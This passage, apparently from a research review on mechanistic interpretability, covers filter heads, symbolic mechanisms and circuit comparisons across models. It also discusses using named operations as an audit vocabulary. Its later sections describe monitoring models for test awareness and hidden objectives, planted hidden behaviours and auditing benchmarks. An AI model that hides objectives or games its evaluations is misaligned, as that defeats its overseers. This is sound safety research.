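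*S^3martCirc* (2026) also describes roles by how a component handles information, not by which information it handles. It reports that circuits for two tasks share roles such as mover heads. Describing roles this way is closer to how programmers use a word like `filter`, which applies whatever the list contains.

Automatic methods for finding circuits also have biases. Li and Subramani ran two of them on the same tasks and measured how much the circuits overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for different tasks. Both methods' circuits might be genuine, since several distinct circuits may implement the same behaviour, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes. But a count of operations based on one method could differ considerably from a count based on another.

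### A survey that would settle the rate

To measure how common these operations are, researchers would have to sample behaviours before knowing whether they could explain them. A practical way is to draw single next-token predictions at random from a log of real use. They should sample right and wrong predictions separately, because an explanation can fit only one of the two groups.

Before looking inside the model, the analysts would publish a list of operations, the intervention tests each must pass, and the time allowed for each case. Each case would then end in one of three results: a named operation, a clear mechanism with no programming name, or no explanation. The number of cases with the second result would measure how much the familiar vocabulary misses. A named operation could account for only a small part of the prediction, so the report should include the size of its effect. The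 analysts should publish every failure, including the cases where they ran out of time.

The observed share would still need correcting for the method's own errors. Let s be the share of real operations that the method detects, and f the share of other behaviours that it wrongly labels as operations:

```
observed share = s · (true share) + f · (1 − true share)

true share     = (observed share − f) / (s − f)
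```

Suppose the survey finds operations in 25% of cases and the false positive rate f is 5%. If the method detects every real operation (s = 100%), the true share is 21%. If it detects 60% of them, the true share is 36%, and if it detects only 30%, the true share is 80%. Without an estimate of s, we can't tell whether operations are fairly rare or very common. Compiled transformers could provide estimates of s and f, but these would probably be too optimistic because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

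With a random sample of 400 cases, the observed 25% would be within about 4 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. If s is 60%, the correction would widen this margin to about 8 points. Gao and colleagues took about a day to analyse each circuit by hand, in models they had trained to be readable, so 400 cases would take one person well over a year.

Tan and colleagues' study partly shows how to reduce this work. They drew random samples from three of their benchmarks and used all of the fourth. Four language models proposed the token where each answer went wrong. People then checked the cases in which at least two models agreed, and approved more than 86% of them. The study also reported how many failures it had to set aside. A survey of operations would need to report its exclusions in the same way, and it would also need interventions to test whether each named operation is really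 there.

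## Do the same operations appear in different models and at different sizes?

Even a careful survey would describe only the model it sampled. Whether its results carry over to other models depends partly on what it means for two models to have the same operation:

| The models share | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A transformation | The result that each starting state leads to | Two programs sort a list by different methods |
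| An algorithm | The intermediate steps as well | Two programs both sort by repeatedly looking for the next larger number |
| Physical parts | The heads, layers and directions that carry out the steps | Two copies of one model |

Two models with the same algorithm also perform the same transformation, but models can perform the same transformation using different algorithms. Researchers can match components between separately trained models only by type and by roughly how deep they sit in the network. The numbering of attention heads is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 19 in layer 35 of Llama-70B to resemble head 19 in layer 35 of another model.

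### Different circuits for one computation

Even a single model can contain several sets of parts that would each do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) shows this in five models from Pythia, an open family that comes in many sizes. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. An automatic method tested the connections between components and removed those that could be cut with little change to the output, leaving a circuit. The researchers ran it three times on each model for each of four word-frequency ranges and for a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

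In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference between circuits for different frequency ranges came from repeating the search with a new sample of words. Those circuits had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical connections, but circuits for the same range overlapped by only 0.39.

The circuits also performed the same function. When the researchers started with the connections that all the ranges shared and added those found in the circuits for only one range, accuracy on the other ranges improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that range. In the four larger models, the connections that most ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

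Redundancy would explain this, because if two heads can both copy the target, a small difference in the sample can decide which one the method removes. The tests can also detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the same analysis found circuits that also differed in function.

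Makou and colleagues did not compare circuits between models. But if two searches of the same model can produce circuits with an overlap below 0.4, a low overlap between two models is weak evidence that they compute differently.

A model can also use different mechanisms for variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that each worked on only one variant of a task. In another case, a circuit for problems with three operands also handled those with two, but the circuit for two did not handle three. Within one model, researchers can test whether one circuit works on the problems another circuit handles. They can't move a circuit into a different model, so they repeat the same swap there and check whether it produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

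### Filter heads in four models

Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for filter heads separately in two Llama and two Gemma models, using questions about object types. The table shows how often a swapped query made the model choose the predicted item.

| Kind of test | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Gemma-9B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object type | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| Profession | 0.756 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.770 |
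| Nationality, with a recall prefix | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
| Country of a landmark, with a recall prefix | 0.492 | 0.670 | 0.492 | 0.455 |

The models share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which is better evidence of a common algorithm than any single score. All four do best on object types, almost as well on professions and much worse on the facts about people and places. Tests for rhyme fail in Gemma-27B (0.018), as they did in Llama-70B. Gemma-27B's filter heads score only 0.055 when the question comes first in both prompts, which suggests that it also has the second route, which stores flags with the items.

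The physical parts differ more. The search selected 42 heads in Gemma-9B, about 6% of the total, compared with fewer than 2% in Llama-70B.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that filter heads become more abstract and portable as models grow. They base this mainly on transfer between tasks, which was slightly weaker in the smaller models. The scores in the table support this for Llama but not for Gemma, where the smaller model did better on three of the four kinds of test, though only the gap for professions is larger than chance would easily explain. The researchers tuned the penalty that limits the number of heads on Llama-70B and used the same value for every model, so tuning it for each model might change the comparison.

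The researchers compare the recurrence of filter heads to convergent evolution, in which distantly related animals develop similar traits, such as the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. The models are less independent than those animals, because they are all transformers and their training data probably overlap a great deal. The researchers also caution that other model families may filter without such heads.

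### Pointers and record references

The evidence for the other operations comes from different sets of models:

| Operation | Models | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter heads | Llama-8B and 70B, Gemma-9B and 27B | Query swaps for object types succeed 82% to 86% of the time | No reported ablations outside Llama-70B |
| Lookbacks | Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B | Swaps show the same steps in all three | Exact directions only in Llama-3-70B |
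| SELECT and LOAD | Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B | The saved state picks the same record in a new table in 100%, 100% and 83% of trials | Native use in Llama |

No model appears in every row, so the table can't show whether one model has all these operations.

The lookback results are good evidence for a shared algorithm, because the swaps led to the predicted answers, which neither prompt would normally produce. But Prakash and colleagues had too little computing power to locate the small sets of directions that carry the labels in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, so they swapped whole vectors in those models. All three models could handle stories with three characters, but none could do so reliably when the characters could see one another.

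Chen and colleagues report that the layers, number of directions and timing of SELECT and LOAD all differ between the three models. In all three, one step chooses a record and another reads a field from it. The evidence is weakest in Llama, where the two fitted rules often failed when combined. A high success rate in the random control also weakens one of the Gemma results. A reference rebuilt in one prompt worked in another 95% of the time, but the control succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 5% in Llama and never in Qwen.

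Chen and colleagues report scores from testing each model separately. Their definition of an operation would allow a stricter test, in which a single rule has to predict the steps of two different models.

Other operations appear less consistently across models. The pointer for swapped boxes was clear in Gemma-9B but not in the Llama models, and a running tally affected the answers of only three of six models.

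### Three-stage symbolic processing

The widest comparison covers 13 open models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models complete patterns like this one:

```
dax gup dax
mip rol mip
tef zin ___       →  tef
```

The rule here is ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, each example would repeat its second word and the answer would be "zin". The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The proposed mechanism has three stages:

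1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They copy that word's place in the example and not the word itself, which turns "dax" into "A".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third word of each example and predict that the next symbol is also "A".
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has the role "A" in the unfinished line, and copy "tef".

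The last stage works like following a pointer, since the symbol "A" leads the model to a word stored elsewhere.

To test the first two stages, the researchers compared examples in which the same word has different roles. For instance, "dax gup dax" and "gup dax dax" both end in "dax", but that final word has the role A in the first and the role B in the second. Patching between such prompts shifted a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters towards the answer that fits the other rule. The patches worked at the examples' third words in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers, as expected under the proposed mechanism.

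Disabling the highest-ranked heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead disabled the lowest-ranked heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head to get the same effect. These tests used only 20 prompts each, but the model normally solves 95% of such problems.

The symbols are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two types of head also carry some information about the particular words. The symbolic induction heads may be the heads already known for contributing to function vectors. Yang and colleagues scored every head for symbolic induction and for its contribution to function vectors, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation with ordinary induction heads was only 0.13. So on this task, the heads that select a function may do so by predicting a symbol.

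| Model family | Evidence for the three stages |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Robust |
| Gemma-2 | Robust |
| Qwen2.5 | Robust |
| GPT-2 | Equivocal |

The GPT-2 models rarely developed symbol abstraction heads. They were also bad at the task, so they may lack the mechanism because they never learned to solve such problems.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) traced the same three stages in three model families and found that they already work when a model still gives few right answers. With one example in the prompt, patching in activations from runs with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. A model that fails a task may therefore already contain the operation but use it too weakly.

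### Architecture or training data?

Separately trained models could develop the same operations because they share the transformer design or because they learn from similar data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tried to separate these causes by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task.

They averaged a network's internal state over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, then used the difference to replace one rule with the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer. They measured it when each network first reached 95% accuracy:

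| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 words, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 rules | Close to 100% |

The networks trained on few words first solved the task with simpler statistics about individual words, and developed the more abstract solution only after much longer training. Such shortcuts are less useful when the data are more varied, which could explain why large models trained on broad collections of text develop similar operations.

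The architecture mattered much less. Replacing the usual attention scores with a small network still gave a flip rate of about 90%. A stack of MLP layers with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

This is limited evidence about language models without attention. The MLP network only ever read five words, and nobody knows how it carries out the rule. The test was also less precise than in the transformer, because Li and Webb changed the network's whole hidden state instead of the vector at one word.

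Li and Webb's transformers also show that models can share a transformation but use different algorithms. Like the large models, they developed symbol abstraction heads, but they developed no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they represented the two words in the unfinished line in separate sets of directions at the last position. Later layers rotated these according to the rule so that the output step could read the right word. Li and Webb suspect that training on more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this.

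### One circuit through training and across sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows a single circuit as models learn. The researchers used Pythia, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model from its training on 300 billion tokens. The task was to complete sentences about Mary and John with the right name. The researchers worked out the circuit in the model with 160 million parameters, then measured how much each step in the circuit contributed at different snapshots and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

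Once the circuit had formed, the importance of each step stayed about the same, but the heads that carried out the steps changed. In the smallest of these models, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up. This is the clearest case of one algorithm being carried out by changing components, because the change happened within a single model.

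The larger models used mostly the same steps, but they had duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model did not use. Some heads play different roles in different model families. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In the original GPT-2 circuit they suppressed the right name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

The heads that copy names appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens, whatever the model's size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that in the much smaller Pythia-14M, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar points in training from different random starting weights. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the timing is similar because all Pythia models learn from the same data. That explanation would fit Li and Webb's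 later results.

Research since 2024 has weakened the case that a single circuit performs this task. Makou and colleagues cite work showing that differently worded prompts produce different circuits for it in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They point out that Tigges and colleagues compared circuits by their heads and didn't test whether the differences affected what the circuits computed. In Makou and colleagues' own copying experiments, keeping every output of a selected component, rather than only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so an analysis of whole heads can make a circuit look more complete than it is.

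### The missing comparisons

Tigges and colleagues studied one model family at many sizes, but only on simple tasks such as choosing a name or a verb form. The evidence for filter heads comes from two sizes per family, and the evidence for SELECT and LOAD from only one. To find out whether size matters, researchers could repeat the query swap across a model family, using every model that can do the task and tuning the search for heads separately for each one.

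State-space models would be a particularly informative test. They read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, so they have no key for each earlier item and no query to swap. If such a model can find the fruit when the question comes after the list, it performs the same transformation as Llama-70B but must use a different mechanism to search. Tests on the summary could then show whether the model still represents "is this a fruit?" separately from the list.

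There is also little evidence about models with extra training in reasoning. Lippl and colleagues studied Phi-4-Reasoning, but looked at steps in its written solutions rather than filters or pointers within a single pass. A model that can write out intermediate results might rely less on its internal operations, or it might use the same ones repeatedly as it writes.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns current frontier models. Most of the models compared here date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest is Llama-3.1-405B. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most frontier models, so the laboratories would have to run the swaps themselves or give others access. A laboratory can publish a detailed analysis of its own commercial model, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they did not test for filter heads, lookbacks or record references, because the papers on those came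 later.

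## Could auditors use these operations as a shared vocabulary?

An auditor examines a model for someone else, such as a regulator or a company that wants to buy it, and has to report the findings in terms that other people can check. "The model filters applicants by qualification" would be more useful to a regulator than a list of 79 attention heads, but only if all its readers understand "filters" the same way.

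Before relying on a named operation, an auditor would need a definition of which behaviour counts and a test that a second auditor can repeat to check the finding. The auditor would also need to know which models and inputs the test works on, and how often it misses the operation or reports it falsely. Finally, the auditor would need a list of other ways a model could produce the same behaviour, because a model can, for example, select applicants without using the operation in the definition.

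### A specimen entry

The entry for "filter" could look like this, with figures from the experiments on Llama-70B:

| Field | Entry for "filter" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The model represents a yes-or-no test separately from the list, matches it against the meaning of each item and selects an item that passes |
| Test 1 | Patch the filter heads' queries into a prompt with a different list and question. The model should pick the item that passes the original test |
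| Test 2 | Disable the same heads. The model should no longer select correctly |
| Controls | Random heads: 0% success on test 1, 99.6% accuracy on test 2 |
| Scope | Short lists of objects or people, with the question after the list. Fails for rhymes |
| Misses on test 1 | 14% for objects, 16% for professions, 37% for nationalities with a recall prefix |
| False alarms | Not measured |
| Other routes | Flags stored while reading the list. Unidentified methods for counting and checking existence |
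| Version | The exact weights and the list of heads |

The miss rates assume that the model really was filtering whenever the swap failed, which nobody has checked case by case.

The entry includes both tests because either alone could mislead. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran them on function vector heads. Disabling 79 of these heads lowered accuracy on the fruit questions by 12 percentage points, but swapping their queries succeeded in only 0.2% of cases. An auditor who only disabled the heads might have listed them as part of the filter.

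Whole heads may also be too large a unit. When the researchers swapped only selected directions within the filter heads, the model still picked the predicted item in 77% of cases for objects and 75% for professions, so a later version of the entry might list directions instead of heads.

### Auditing a shortlist

Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to shortlist nurses and instructs it to choose people who hold a nursing licence. An auditor suspects that the model also favours younger applicants. The auditor runs the model on real applications, saves the filter heads' queries from the end of the prompt, and patches them into a prompt with four invented applicants.

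In a toy version, the first number in each vector stands for holding a licence and the second for being young:

```
                  licensed, 30   licensed, 58   unlicensed, 30   unlicensed, 58
key               (3, 3)         (3, 0)         (0, 3)           (0, 0)

query (2, 0), licence only
  weight          0.499          0.499          0.001            0.001

query (2, 1), licence and youth
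  weight          0.950          0.047          0.002            0.000
```

The two licensed applicants receive equal attention with the first query, but with the second, the younger one receives about 20 times as much as the older one, which reveals a criterion the hospital never gave. To check whether this criterion affects the shortlist, the auditor could put the licence-only query into the original run and see whether the model chooses different people.

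Nobody has run such an audit, and it would go well beyond the entry's scope. Job applications are much longer than "peach", and a model might have to infer someone's age from a graduation date.

The audit also depends on the order of the prompt. Hiring software would probably give its instructions before the applications, so the model could mark each candidate as it processes the applications. The query at the end would then mainly find the marked candidates, and it could look harmless even if the marks were based on age. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries from question-first prompts into question-last ones, as the auditor would, this worked in only 40% of cases in Llama-70B and 19% in Gemma-27B.

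The auditor could detect the marking as in the filter experiments, by replacing each application's vectors with those the same application produces in a text without hiring instructions. But this wouldn't reveal why the model marked anyone. To find out, the auditor would have to change one detail, such as the graduation date, and see who gets marked. It would be simpler to make the same change and compare the shortlists, which requires no access to the model's internals. Checking for marks wouldn't work if the software submitted each application in a separate prompt, because there would be no list to search.

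Tests on inputs and outputs can miss bias too. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that interventions inside models often indicated substantial bias where such tests showed little. The paper's method doesn't identify an operation, so the results support auditing a model's internals in general more than they support reading queries.

### Probes and their controls

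Sen Sharma and colleagues also suggest a simpler use for filter heads, as probes that need no training. They save a query for each class from prompts such as "find the animal", then classify an item by the query that best matches its key:

```
class of item = the class c with the largest   q_c · ( h · W_K )
```

Here h is the item's residual stream, and W_K is the matrix the head uses to make keys. They tried this with head 19 in layer 35 on 238 objects from 16 classes. For comparison, they used the vectors the model uses to turn its final state into words. They plot the filter head's accuracy for each layer and describe it as strong, but don't give a number in the text.

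This probe can't learn the task from labeled examples, which removes a common doubt about probes. But it always returns one of the 16 classes, even for an item that belongs to none of them. It also shows only what the head would match, not that the model used the match.

The researchers also asked the model to identify the false information in a paragraph about the astronomer Carl Sagan, and filter heads attended to the sentence that wrongly credits him with *The God Delusion*. A few examples can't provide an error rate, which an auditor would need before using this as a lie detector.

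An error rate can also mislead if the test cases are too easy. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a detector for when a model looks up a website's IP address in a record in the prompt. For each model, they chose up to 20 attention heads based on how much each contributed to the answer, then removed those that also responded to network terms when there was no record. This left between one and nine heads. A simple classifier on these heads was almost perfect on new examples of the same kind.

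In the most revealing control, the prompt contained a request for the IP address but no record to retrieve it from. The table shows how often the detector wrongly reported a retrieval.

| Model | Accuracy on new examples | No record, before removing heads | No record, after removing heads | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
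| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 16.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 17.0% |

In the Gemma models, the detector responds to the wording of the question, and its accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't reveal this. The heads may still take part in retrieval, since disabling them made the right answer less likely, but their activity doesn't prove that retrieval has occurred.

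On more natural prompts, the detectors flagged all 25 retrievals across the five models, but they also wrongly flagged 13 of 25 other cases. An entry for "lookup" in a shared vocabulary would therefore need a false-alarm rate for each model, measured on prompts similar to those in the use being audited.

### Which words to use

Even a well-tested vocabulary is of little use if its words don't match what the components do. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) found this in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* when they built the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a searchable catalogue of model components. Each record lists a component's identifier, the concepts the component responds to, its relations to other components, some statistics and a suggested intervention. The records for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads also describe attention patterns.

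Their first vocabulary for GPT-2 had 48 concepts from the surface of the text, such as nouns, subjects and punctuation. They tested it on 16 heads whose roles earlier research had described, and counted a head as recovered if its main concept matched its role with a correlation above 0.30. Only three passed. A second vocabulary had just four concepts, which describe where a head attends:

- the word that would continue a repeated sequence
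- the person who receives something in the sentences about Mary and John
- the previous token
- the current token

This recovered 13 of the 16 heads. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the researchers chose the new concepts after seeing the first vocabulary fail, and took them from the same research that many of the heads' names came from. But the result shows why a vocabulary for attention heads should describe how they move information instead of which words they attend to.

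A matching description doesn't establish that a head matters for the behaviour. Chouman and colleagues searched the catalogue for heads involved in the task with Mary and John, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name those heads restored. The top 30 restored 41%, compared with 23% for 30 random heads. The top seven restored only 3.7%, slightly less than seven random heads did. An auditor could use the catalogue to choose candidate heads, but would still have to test whether they affect the behaviour.

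### Letting agents write the entries

A vocabulary would grow slowly if people had to write every entry by hand. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this work. The agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by writing and running code for an intervention. If the test fails, the agent can try again up to twice. It then assigns one of five tags based on operations in RASP.

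The agents explained 163 components from 84 small transformers that implement known programs:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | MLP layer | 15 |
| Mapper | Transforms each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | Attention head | 32 |
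| Router | Moves content between positions | Attention head | 11 |

The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right tag for 79% of the components, and the worst for 67%. These scores are less impressive given that labeling every MLP layer "mapper" and every attention head "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163, or 64%. The written descriptions of what each component does are harder to guess, and the best agent scored only 0.59 out of 1 on these. Agents did better at inferring the overall task, with up to 83% correct.

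Most failures happened when the agents tested their explanations. The agent based on GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its experiments often tested only part of the proposed explanation. Newer models would probably make fewer coding errors, but designing a test that could prove an explanation wrong is a separate skill.

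Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without the fixed procedure. It identified the overall task just as often, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. A correct guess from the inputs and outputs is no evidence about the mechanism, so an auditor needs the record of the experiment as much as the explanation.

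Results on the small transformers also didn't predict results on a larger model. For a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, Claude described eight of ten components correctly. The agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, got seven wrong. In every case, the agents received the circuit and didn't have to find it.

### What laboratories use now

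Laboratories already use evidence from inside models in audits. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's testing), Anthropic describes "white-box" analyses and large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the methods include features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", directions that represent emotions, and a tool that describes activations in words but may make things up. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looks for signals that the model recognises a test without mentioning it, then suppresses them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

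These are features and directions, not operations such as filters or lookups. A "security bypass" feature can alert an auditor that the model represents the idea of bypassing security, but the same feature might be active both when the model plans a bypass and when it warns against one. An auditor who identified an operation would also know what the model does with the information.

OpenAI's published alignment evidence relies heavily on behaviour and written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment tests and cases where the model's reasoning discusses how it will be graded. OpenAI cautions there that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that it monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour.

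Google DeepMind has released a large set of open interpretability tools. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that one aim is to find discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. The release lets outsiders study open models, but doesn't show what evidence Google uses to audit Gemini.

The closest thing to a shared vocabulary for audits also consists of features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a model's activations with features from a panel of reference models, then examines the activity those features can't describe. The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models to pursue three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. Features in the leftover activity were 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued an objective as on control prompts. Suppressing them reduced the rate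 of the behaviour from 100% to 0%. Auditors can use the leftover activity as evidence because it may be specific to the audited model.

### Benefits and costs

Common definitions would make models easier to compare. The query swaps already let an auditor see, for instance, that filter heads handle nationalities better in Llama-70B than in Gemma-27B. The reasoning steps that Lippl and colleagues labeled could support similar comparisons of written solutions. Fixed terms also help with automation, since software can't count or search for operations that every research group names differently.

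Developers could also use the entries for debugging. For example, an entry could record Tang and colleagues' finding that some models suppress a removed object everywhere. Developers of an inventory system could then test specific cases of this before they use the model.

It is less clear that examining a model's internals helps auditors find problems they don't already suspect. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an auditing agent identified behaviours that researchers had trained models to hide. In one group of models, tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In another, they made almost no difference, and the best tools that used only inputs and outputs did better overall. *Pando* (2026) found that access to internals helps only when the tool isolates the features that drive the model's decision. When models explained their decisions honestly,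 asking them worked at least as well.

A tested operation might meet that condition, but nobody seems to have tried operations in such a contest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise in normal training.

The greatest danger is false reassurance. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. In the hospital example, finding an age criterion in the query would be a good reason to investigate further. Finding none would prove very little, because the model might mark candidates while reading or use a method that has no name yet. Even a positive result may not identify a unique mechanism, since different explanations can pass the same tests. Audit reports should therefore list the methods the auditor checked and not state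 generally that the model "does not filter by age".

The entries would also need updating with each release. A list of filter heads applies to only one model, and further training can move an operation to other heads, as happened with name copying in Pythia. Auditors could reuse the definition and the test, but they would have to find the heads, measure the error rates and look for other routes again each time.
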